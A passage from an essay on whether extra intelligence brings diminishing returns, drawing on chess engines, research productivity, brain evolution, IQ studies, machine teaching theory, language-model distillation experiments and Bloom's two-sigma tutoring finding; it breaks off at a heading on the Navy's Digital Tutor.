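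The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that learned by playing against itself, have trained versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. The version without a knight has beaten grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Larger handicaps and slower games favour the human. A careful player with an extra piece should win, so the engine needs its opponent to make mistakes, and it does best by keeping the position complicated. A superintelligence that began with little money or few allies would be in a similar position, and extra intelligence might decide the outcome even if it had seemed useless in an even contest. But some handicaps are too great for any amount of skill to overcome, as when a player has only a king and can't win.

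Chess also doesn't support the idea that human ability lies near a natural limit. Computers overtook the world champion in the 1990s, and the line in Felten's graph continued straight past that point. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that the program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than the former champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second. A crude estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁶, over three million times as many. Kasparov's brain hadn't evolved to play chess, so most of its computing power didn't contribute to his play. Yudkowsky suspects that scientists' brains are similarly inefficient at science.

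The pattern that Felten described extends beyond chess. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The diminishing returns in chess might depend on the scale used to measure progress, but those in weather forecasting don't. Forecasters measure progress in days of warning, which is what farmers and sailors want, and because weather is chaotic, each extra day requires multiplying the precision again. Thorstad also observes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

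### Do ideas get harder to find faster than researchers improve?

The philosopher Thorstad challenges the claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

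His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines would not create a new supply of easy ideas.

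The chip figures also show how gradual the decline can be. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each needed roughly 15 percent more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also made the researchers 15 percent more productive, the industry could have kept up its pace without adding researchers. Unlike human chip designers, AI researchers might get cleverer as chips improve.

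The outcome therefore depends on whether the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the researchers' ability. Suppose that the first doubling of machine intelligence takes a year, and that each doubling also doubles the machines' capacity for research. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, intelligence still explodes, even though ideas are getting harder to find. The second doubling takes nine months, the third less than seven, and all the doublings until the machines hit a physical limit would fit into four years. If every doubling needs three times as much research as the last, progress slows. The second takes 18 months, the third 27, and the tenth 38 years.

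Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how narrow the dividing line can be. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average slightly below 1, it would have died away. He argues that we need to know the returns on each round of self-improvement, and nobody has measured them. He doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

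The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he cites Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. These objections seem right, but they don't settle whether growing intelligence could keep up with harder problems. Thorstad has good evidence that the problems get harder, but it comes from drugs and chips developed by human researchers, whose own intelligence stayed the same.

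### Why did evolution stop at the human brain?

Another argument for shrinking returns is that evolution would have given us larger brains if they had been worth having. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history.

But a better brain spreads through a population only if, despite its drawbacks, the individuals who have it raise more surviving children. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. The human brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain growth could therefore have stopped because larger brains no longer thought much better, because better thinking no longer led to more children, or because the drawbacks had become too great. Only the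 first explanation bears on the limits of intelligence.

Neither constraint applies to machines in the same way. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and while a brain runs on about 20 watts, a large data centre can draw several million times as much. Yudkowsky is cautious about the birth canal argument because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, so human head size may not be right at the limit.

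He also argues that our earlier evolution is evidence against shrinking gains. If extra thinking were nearly worthless, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy would lead evolution to shrink the brain. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and successive improvements did not each take ten times as long as the last. Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in intelligence have not required exponentially larger brains, although he concedes that the evidence is hard to quantify and that selection may have come to favour intelligence more strongly over time.

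The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to speech and writing, which let knowledge build up over generations. If so, our ancestors crossed a threshold that a smarter machine can't cross again. Yudkowsky answers that people may be only slightly past it. We pass on our knowledge slowly, in words, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

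### Do the ablest people gain less from extra ability?

If the gains from intelligence shrank sharply near the top of the human range, the smartest people should do little better than those who are merely clever. A popular version of this idea is that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120.

Brown, Wai and Chabris tested whether the gains shrink in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), using four long-term studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. A straight line explained an average of between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation among people, depending on the kind of outcome. At the upper end, an extra standard deviation (SD) of ability went with about half an SD more of the outcome. At the lower end, there was almost no link. A curve explained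 only another 0.1 percent of the variation on average, and they found no point beyond which more ability stopped helping.

Few people in an ordinary sample are exceptionally able, so that study provides little evidence about the extreme top. Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who, at around age 13, did exceptionally well on an entrance test meant for university applicants. Even within the top 1 percent, the highest scorers went on to earn doctorates, publish scientific work and obtain patents more often than those who had only just qualified. The top quarter of the group achieved some of these outcomes several times as often as the bottom quarter.

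Both results are evidence against a plateau within the human range, but neither is evidence about what happens above it. Able children may also have had better schools or richer parents, which would make ability look more useful than it is. Many rewards go to whoever comes first, so someone with a small advantage can win a professorship without producing much more knowledge. The scale also matters, as it does in chess. Psychologists adjust IQ scores to form a bell curve, and a straight line on that scale may be curved on another, so it would be a mistake to predict results at an "IQ of 1,000" by extending the line.

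### Speed, memory and copies

Chollet may be right that the quality of thought levels off, but a superintelligence could still think faster than we do, keep more in mind, or run many copies of itself at once.

Sotala reports that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually handle about three causes and six steps, probably because of limited working memory. One professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert people named only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their politics. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables, and Sotala argues that including even a few more than people can manage might greatly improve predictions. The forecasting contests offer only modest support for this so far, since bots that can read much more than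 any professional have matched the professionals but not beaten them.

Dividing up the work also helps. In the forecasting tournaments that Sotala describes, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.01 to 0.05 in Brier score, on the scale used earlier. Correcting an error of 10 to 22 percentage points in every forecast would improve the score by the same amount. Each team member still had to read much of the same material and explain it to the others in writing. An AI system could pursue several lines of research at once and share the results directly.

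People combine their intelligence badly, as a chess game from 1999 shows. Kasparov played online against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He was reading the team's online discussions during the game, which Yudkowsky admits weakens the evidence considerably. Even so, no member of the team could copy a strong player's skill or hand over a half-finished analysis. Every human expert has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas a trained AI system can be copied and running in a thousand places within hours.

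How much the copies add is uncertain. In the pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them might check an argument less well than a dozen people who think differently from one another.

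On Noahpinion, Smith is more optimistic and expects large economic gains even if machines never think much better than a clever person. Societies can build data centres faster than they can add people, so investment could increase the amount of thinking that gets done. Machines might also gather the practical knowledge scattered among a firm's workers. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can write down how to make them, because each employee knows different tricks and may not notice using them. Smith imagines sensors and smart glasses recording everything workers do, so that an AI system could find the useful tricks and suggest improvements. Other firms could then catch up much faster. His "cloud laws" would bring further gains, though people could only use them, not learn them.

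Smith says that none of this depends on raw intelligence. Towell would disagree, since he regards holding hundreds of variables in mind at once as a different kind of thinking. So the dispute over whether intelligence levels off is partly about what counts as intelligence. The two largely agree that a machine with a much larger working memory could do things that people can't.

### Bottlenecks outside the mind

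A fast and brilliant mind may still have to wait for the rest of the world. Suppose that a machine can do a share p of a job s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a machine can speed up only the part of a job that takes 90% of the time, doing that part 10 times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast. No machine can make the whole job more than 10 times as fast. Thorstad uses this limit to argue that a single step that is hard to speed up can hold up the whole process of self-improvement.

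Software may already be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads did not rise to match. By the formula, 2.8 times as much coding and 1.3 times as many releases would mean coding had been about 36 percent of the work of a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. These figures are rough because 180 percent is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. The rest of the job, such as testing and deciding what to build, may also speed up as AI systems take on more of it.

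Amodei's essay on the returns to intelligence lists several other bottlenecks. Experiments on cells and animals take time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects intelligence to get around many of these eventually, and predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The formula allows this tenfold speed-up only if machines can accelerate at least nine tenths of the work.

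Yudkowsky suggests looking at whether a field's equipment sits idle to see if the field is short of thinking or short of facts. Many laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, so their equipment isn't what holds them back. Large telescopes and particle accelerators run on tight schedules, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so faster or better thinking should help there most. When thinking is plentiful, it makes sense to spend more on instruments, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do so. But he acknowledges that building them is slow compared with rewriting a program, so the need for instruments could limit its progress for some time.

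## How much does a better teacher help a machine learner?

Machines are good subjects for testing how much a better teacher helps. A researcher can copy a student model, give each copy a different teacher, and test all the copies on the same questions, which nobody can do with a child or a dog. For some very simple learners, mathematicians have also worked out how much the best possible teacher could help.

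### The value of well-chosen examples

Suppose a machine has to learn when fruit is ripe enough to pick. Ripeness runs from 0 to 1, and fruit should be picked only if its ripeness is above a cut-off that the machine doesn't know. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding such a cut-off to within 0.001.

Labels on random pieces of fruit place the cut-off somewhere between the ripest "no" and the least ripe "yes". With n examples that gap is typically around 1/n, so an accuracy of one in a thousand takes on the order of 1,000 examples. If the machine can choose which fruit is labelled, it can pick the middle of the remaining range each time and halve the range with every label. Ten labels are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above. For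 an accuracy of one in a million, the machine would need about a million random examples or 20 chosen ones, but still only two from the teacher.

Machine teaching is the mathematical study of choosing the best examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. Its basic measure is the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that is enough to teach any concept in a given class. For cut-offs, the teaching dimension is two. It can also be two for much more complicated tasks, such as separating spam from ordinary email using a thousand measurements of each message, if the program always draws the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Two messages that mirror each other across the right boundary are then enough to teach the program that boundary.

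The teacher's two pieces of fruit work so well because their exact ripeness carries the information, to three decimal places. A learner that can't see such small differences gets less out of them. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, treats the case of a learner with poor eyesight, for which a pair of examples takes more effort the closer together they are. If the examples are a distance ε apart and the effort is c/ε, the teacher should minimize

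ln ε + c/ε

where the first term measures how uncertain the learner remains. The sum is smallest when ε equals c. A learner with worse eyesight (a larger c) therefore needs more widely spaced examples and ends up with a vaguer idea of the cut-off, even though its teacher is perfect.

In the original example, the teacher makes learning about 500 times faster than random examples do, but the learner ends up knowing the same cut-off to the same accuracy. Teaching dimension measures how quickly a learner can learn, not the limit of what it can learn, which depends on what it can represent.

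### What a perfect teacher cannot do

Zhu describes his imaginary teacher as "almost omnipotent". It knows the right answer, every idea the learner could hold, and how the learner will react to any example, but it can teach only by showing examples. If the learner can't hold the right answer, the teacher can at best lead it to the closest idea it can hold. Suppose fruit is unripe below 0.4 on a ripeness scale from 0 to 1 and rotten above 0.9, but the learner can represent only a single cut-off. The best lesson teaches it a cut-off at 0.4, so if ripeness is spread evenly, it will misjudge a tenth of all fruit however many more examples it sees.

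Some ideas are easy to represent but slow to teach. Suppose that at most one of 20 closed boxes contains a prize. A teacher can show that the prize is in box 7 by opening that box, but can show that there is no prize only by opening all 20, because the prize could be in any box that is still closed. A learner with no teacher could also find out that there is no prize by opening all 20, so in this case even the best possible teacher doesn't reduce the number of boxes that have to be opened. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) uses the general version of this example, in which teaching "none" takes all n items.

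The difficulty disappears if the learner knows that someone is trying to help. A helpful teacher would have opened the winning box if there were one, so a learner that is shown nothing can conclude that all the boxes are empty. The number of examples needed in the worst case, which for this kind of learner is called the recursive teaching dimension, falls from 20 to 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that children, too, often respond differently when they can tell that someone is teaching them. A human teacher could simply say "they're all empty", but in this theory teachers can only give examples.

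A teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Suppose the task is to learn the slope of a line through zero from one point on it, and the learner is cautious, so it shrinks its estimate towards zero. From a point (x, y) it estimates the slope as

xy / (x² + λ)

where a larger λ means more caution. If the true slope is 1 and λ is 1, the honest example (1, 1) leads to an estimate of 0.5. A teacher who knows about the caution can exaggerate and show (1, 2), which gives exactly 1. But if λ is really 2, the same exaggerated example gives 0.67. One example can't be exactly right for both learners, which is why Zhu and colleagues conclude that a teacher who must give a whole class the same lesson generally can't teach everyone perfectly, even with complete knowledge of each pupil. The loss may be small, however. The honest example (10, 10) gives estimates of 0.99 and 0.98, because a point further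 from zero matters more than the learner's caution.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner can test it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher and a learner that describe the same pictures with different features, so the teacher can't see what the learner has learned so far. The teacher sets short exams and uses the answers to build a "virtual learner", a model of the learner that uses the teacher's features. It then picks the example that would help the virtual learner most. Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the learner learns faster this way than from random examples.

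The virtual learner's accuracy depends on the kind of answers the student gives. If the student answers with a number, such as how confident it is, the teacher can reconstruct the student's state exactly, using as many questions as there are features in the teacher's own description. If the student answers only yes or no, the teacher can only approximate that state. Even then, the proof assumes that the teacher knows the rule by which the student learns from its mistakes, which no teacher knows about a child.

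Finding the best set of examples is NP-hard even for some simple learners, so human teachers probably miss many good lessons, and a superintelligence could find some of them. But Zhu and colleagues note that most models in this theory place no limit on what the student can store or compute, so we can learn little from them about teaching a student with a poor memory.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In one kind of distillation, training adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student can learn more from each sentence this way than from ordinary text alone, because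 the teacher's probabilities show how plausible the other tokens were as well as which one came next.

Another kind uses only what the teacher writes. Researchers give the teacher problems with known answers, and it writes out its reasoning (a "chain of thought") and an answer for each. They discard the solutions with wrong answers and train the student to give a higher probability to each token in the rest. They then test the student on new problems without the teacher's help. Both kinds count as teaching in the sense used here, because the student keeps the same architecture and changes only through its normal way of learning.

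*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, measured how well students learn from teachers' probabilities. It measured error by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.25 has an error of 1.39. According to Apple's summary of the study, teachers with lower error generally produced students with lower error, but past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to differences in what the teacher and the student can represent and learn, not just to differences in size.

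They also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training on text if both go on long enough. It is faster only when the student gets a limited amount of training and the teacher already exists or will serve many students. As with the cut-off, a good teacher brought the student to roughly the same level sooner. The result may not hold for a teacher that knows something its students could never find in their ordinary training text, as a superintelligence presumably would.

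Each student may have a best size of teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) found that the best teacher's size grew in proportion to the student's, in experiments with models of under 3 billion parameters. If that rule holds, making a teacher ever larger would eventually stop helping a small student. However, an earlier version of the paper shows that its students were copies of their teachers with some parameters deleted, and students that developed independently may behave differently.

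### Do small models learn worse from strong teachers?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, in which Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of 7,500 training problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry. One comparison used versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters as teachers. The other used two teachers with about 32 billion parameters each, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones, often reconsidering earlier steps. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores, in percent, on five mathematics tests that range from school problems to competitions.

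| Student's parameters (billions) | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest students learned more from the small teacher and from short solutions, while the largest learned more from the large teacher and long solutions. Four students from another model family, Llama, showed a similar pattern, which Li, Yue and colleagues call the small model learnability gap. One small student trained on long solutions kept repeating its reasoning and never gave an answer. Size was not the only cause, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics learned better from strong teachers than a general model of the same size.

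The evidence is stronger for the effect of long solutions than for the effect of a large teacher. Only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Two of the five tests have just 30 and 40 problems, so one problem on either changes a student's average by at least half a point. A lead of 0.8 points could therefore be a difference of one or two problems.

The table also shows that the student mattered much more than the teacher. Changing the teacher moved the smallest student's score by less than 6 points. Under the teacher that wrote long solutions, the largest student scored 58 points higher than the smallest. By the earlier test of varying the teaching while keeping the learner the same, the limit on the smallest model seems to lie mostly in the model itself. But all four teachers came from one family and taught by writing out solutions, so a very different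 kind of lesson might have worked better.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran the Qwen experiments and added the students' scores before distillation, which had been missing. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, so much of the original study compared how much harm different teachers did. The students had already learned a good deal of mathematics, and training on another model's solutions seems to have disrupted it.

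Kajitsuka and colleagues raised a second objection, that Li, Yue and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. This compares the quality of explanations fairly, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher could solve. So Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher use all its correct solutions, and chose 15 tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students, such as closing a sequence of brackets correctly or sorting words alphabetically. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had 14 and 72 billion.

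Distillation now usually helped, though not on every task. On eight of the 11 tasks where both teachers reliably improved the students, the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher, a sign of the capacity gap. In the comparison between short and long solutions, only two of ten tasks showed signs of the gap. The choice of teacher hardly mattered on average across all 15 tasks, with students scoring 67.49 under the 14-billion-parameter teacher and 67.95 under the 72-billion-parameter one.

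Kajitsuka and colleagues advise choosing the stronger teacher when it is much better at the task and distillation has been shown to help. The advice is sensible, but it relies mainly on two tasks. On the brackets task, the larger, stronger teacher helped mostly by supplying more correct solutions, rather than better explanations. It solved 90 training problems and the smaller teacher solved 49, and their students ended up 18.5 points apart on average. When both teachers could use only the problems that both had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points.

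Distillation changed some individual scores dramatically. On a task with several steps of arithmetic, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 27 percent before distillation, 58 after lessons from the smaller teacher and 89 after lessons from the larger one, about as good as a student six times its size without lessons. On the same task, the larger teacher reduced the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 95 to 88. On an object-counting task, each of the four teachers reduced that student's score from 82 to between 40 and 56. Individual figures are unreliable because each task had only about 100 test questions and most experiments were run only once, but the largest changes are too big to be sampling error alone.

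### Correcting the student's own work

A student that only copies perfect solutions doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, because when it makes one in a test, it faces a situation that never came up in training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher assesses every token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in which the teacher supplies the reward.

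At each token, the penalty is

ln p − ln q

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token it wrote, and q is the probability that the teacher gives to the same token. If the student was 80 percent sure of a step that the teacher considers only 10 percent likely, the penalty is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the teacher considers the step 90 percent likely, the penalty is slightly below zero. Training adjusts the student to make the average penalty smaller. A reward for the final answer gives one piece of feedback per solution, whereas this method gives feedback on every word.

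Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the method works well enough for several AI companies to use it. But they found cases in which a strong teacher failed to improve a student and a weaker one succeeded. In one experiment, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from two teachers with 4 billion each and broadly similar test scores. It learned much more from the teacher whose likely next words overlapped more with its own before training. Its overlap with the other teacher reached a similar level during training, but its score remained lower.

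The teacher also needed something new to teach. A 7-billion-parameter model with the same training as its 1.5-billion-parameter student taught the student little, even though it scored higher on tests. After further training with reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model became a much better teacher.

In one experiment, Li, Zuo and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. They used on-policy distillation to train one copy on the student's weaker, earlier version and another on a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the student. Both copies fell back to about the level the student had before reinforcement learning. Distillation had taught them to write like their teachers, and the 7-billion-parameter teacher wrote much like the student's earlier version. This result is hard to reconcile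 with the idea that a teacher's value depends on how well it does the task.

Even the teachers that failed usually gave correct solutions better marks than wrong ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that small changes to the student's writing barely affected those marks, so the student couldn't tell how to improve. A chess beginner might have the same trouble if a trainer said only that a grandmaster would have played differently.

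The best teacher can depend on the student's size here too. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scored teachers on how well their guidance fitted what the student needed. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the best teacher was a copy of the student that could see a correct solution, and its guidance scored two to three times as high as that of larger models. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model was the best teacher on one set of reading questions. These scores don't show how much each student would have learned.

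Letting a teacher see the solution has a drawback that Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) call "privilege illusion" in *DOPD*. Part of such a teacher's lead comes from skill, which it may be able to pass on, and part comes from information that the student won't have in the test. In their experiments, students of teachers with extra hints improved a little faster at first and then got worse. Their method relies on the teacher mainly where the teacher stays ahead after the student has seen the same hints. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 7.5 points on average with language models. A superintelligence's lead could also come partly from things that a pupil can't gain by imitating its answers, such as a much larger working memory.

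### When does a stronger teacher help?

Most of these results make sense given what the student still has to learn. A stronger teacher helps when the student can't yet do the task, the teacher has relevant skills that the student's earlier training didn't provide, and the lessons are close enough to the student's own way of working for the student to imitate them. The 0.5-billion-parameter student had a lot of arithmetic left to learn, and it learned best from the largest teacher. Students that already had good mathematical skills often lost some of them.

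The capacity gap is a smaller obstacle than it appears, because in nearly all these experiments the "teacher" did not design lessons for the student. It either solved the problem in its own way or scored the student's work by how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Similarly, a mathematician who reads research papers to ten-year-olds will do worse than their usual teacher, but this doesn't show that mathematicians can't teach children. A stronger teacher that could choose its lessons need never do worse than a weaker one, because it could always write exactly what the weaker one would have written. It is harder to say whether it could do much better, since few experiments have tested teachers that design lessons for a particular student.

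Researchers have tried to close the gap by adapting the lesson in several ways, with mixed results. Shorter explanations helped all five of the smallest students in Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments, by between 0.6 and about 7 points. But on Kajitsuka and colleagues' tasks, the teacher that wrote long solutions had slightly better students on average, at 69.09 compared with 68.09. Long reasoning probably does most harm when a small model learns to imitate its style without being able to follow it. The mathematics students changed most in their use of words like "wait" and "but".

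Mixing easy and hard lessons looked more promising. Li, Yue and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, and it scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. But Kajitsuka and colleagues found that training on mixed lessons had also adjusted the students' parameters only a tenth as many times. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter student the same number of adjustments either way, ordinary lessons from the large teacher worked at least as well as the mixture. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from making fewer adjustments.

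Another remedy is a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized model that learns from the large model and then teaches the small one. Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced the idea in work on image recognition, and *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists it among the established responses to the capacity gap. An assistant can pass on only what it has learned, so a chain of assistants can make a hard skill easier to learn but can't give the last student the capacity for it.

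Three remedies for on-policy distillation make the teacher easier to learn from without making it more capable. Li, Zuo and colleagues helped some failing students learn by first having them copy complete solutions from the teacher, so that the two wrote more alike before the marking began. Using problems from the teacher's training also helped, though the student's answers became less varied. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* limits how strongly extreme marks can affect the student.

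*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) instead changes the student, by letting it pass information through the same parts of its network more than once. This gives the student more computation without a smarter teacher, but it is closer to changing a pupil's brain than to improving the lesson.

### What carries over to people and animals?

The mathematical limits apply to any learner that fits their assumptions. A dog that has no way to represent a rule can't learn it from any choice of examples, though a clever trainer may find a simpler rule that works most of the time. Teachers also have to find out what the learner knows, which is hard with animals because a rat that presses one of two levers gives only a yes-or-no answer. Adaptive programs for training laboratory animals and AI tutors for pupils both adjust the next task to the learner's last answers,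 much as Liu and colleagues' teacher does.

Unlike most of these machine students, people can ask questions, learn a rule from one sentence instead of a hundred examples, and understand that a teacher has chosen an example for a reason. Teachers of people may therefore need far fewer examples than the theory requires. The theory is probably a better guide for animals, which can't use language to make up for a lack of examples.

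The harm that strong teachers did to some student models probably carries over less well to people. In a language model, the same parameters support many skills, so thousands of small adjustments to improve one can damage others. A person who sits through a lecture they can't follow wastes an hour but doesn't usually forget what they already knew. A teacher who is too advanced for a human pupil is therefore more likely to be useless than harmful, although a bored or discouraged pupil may give up.

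Machine students are also far easier to observe and to practise on. In on-policy distillation, training can use the exact probability that the student gave to every word it wrote, whereas a human tutor sees only the words. If a lesson goes badly, researchers can restore the student's old parameters and try another. This lets them find a good lesson by trial and error without understanding why it works. A superintelligence teaching a child could not undo a bad lesson, and could rehearse only on a simulated pupil built from what the child had said and done so far.

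## How much do the best tutors improve human learners?

The best-known estimate of how much good teaching helps human pupils comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He claimed in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) that a good tutor raises the average pupil 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average of an ordinary class. That is the threshold suggested earlier for "dramatically better". If human tutors could reliably produce such a gain, a machine that taught no better than they do could transform education by tutoring every child.

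### Where Bloom's figure came from

Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught probability or map-making to pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades, in 11 lessons over three weeks, and assigned each pupil at random to one of three kinds of teaching. Some pupils learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Others learned in a class of the same size with "mastery learning", in which the teacher sets short tests, goes over what each pupil missed, and tests them again. The rest had a tutor, alone or with one or two other pupils. At the end, the average pupil scored about 1 standard deviation higher with mastery learning than in the ordinary class, and about 2 higher with a tutor. About 90 percent of the tutored pupils reached a level that only the top 20 percent reached in the ordinary class.

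Bloom concluded that most pupils could learn far more than they do. His strongest evidence was that aptitude seemed to matter less with tutoring. In ordinary classes, pupils' earlier aptitude scores had a correlation of 0.60 with their final scores, accounting for 36 percent of the variation. With tutoring, the correlation fell to 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variation. But Bloom acknowledged that the correlation was low because the tutored pupils' scores were so close together. When most pupils do well on a test, their scores don't show how much the strongest and weakest differ.

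Forty years later, Paul von Hippel re-examined the two dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, an article for Education Next. He found that the experiments were well designed and the 2 SD gain was real, but that tutoring alone hadn't produced it. Tutored pupils who scored below 80 or 90 percent on a quiz got extra help and a second quiz, which gave them about an hour more teaching a week. In the third week of Anania's experiment, their scores rose by 30 percentage points between the first quiz and the second. The mastery-learning pupils had the same extra quizzes without a tutor and gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring. The tutors also had special training that the class teachers did not.

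The test was also narrow, covering only a topic that the pupils had never studied before. Suppose a broad mathematics test has 20 topics, marks on each topic have an SD of 10, and marks on any two topics have a correlation of 0.5. The SD of the total is then about 145 marks. A pupil who gains 2 SD on one topic gains 20 marks, which is only 0.14 SD on the whole test. A 1982 review found the same pattern in real studies, with tutoring raising scores by an average of 0.84 SD on tests that the researchers had written themselves, but by only 0.27 SD on standardized tests.

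Across all 65 studies in that review, the average gain was 0.33 SD, and only one study found a gain of 2 SD. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found an average gain of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached 2 SD. The quality of tutoring makes a large difference. In Chicago, private companies gave disadvantaged pupils about half an hour of tutoring a week, which raised their scores by 0.06 SD. Saga Education later tutored pupils there for 45 minutes a day, with one trained tutor for every two pupils, and raised their mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. That doubled or even tripled the pupils' normal yearly gain and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil.

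### The Navy's Digital Tutor

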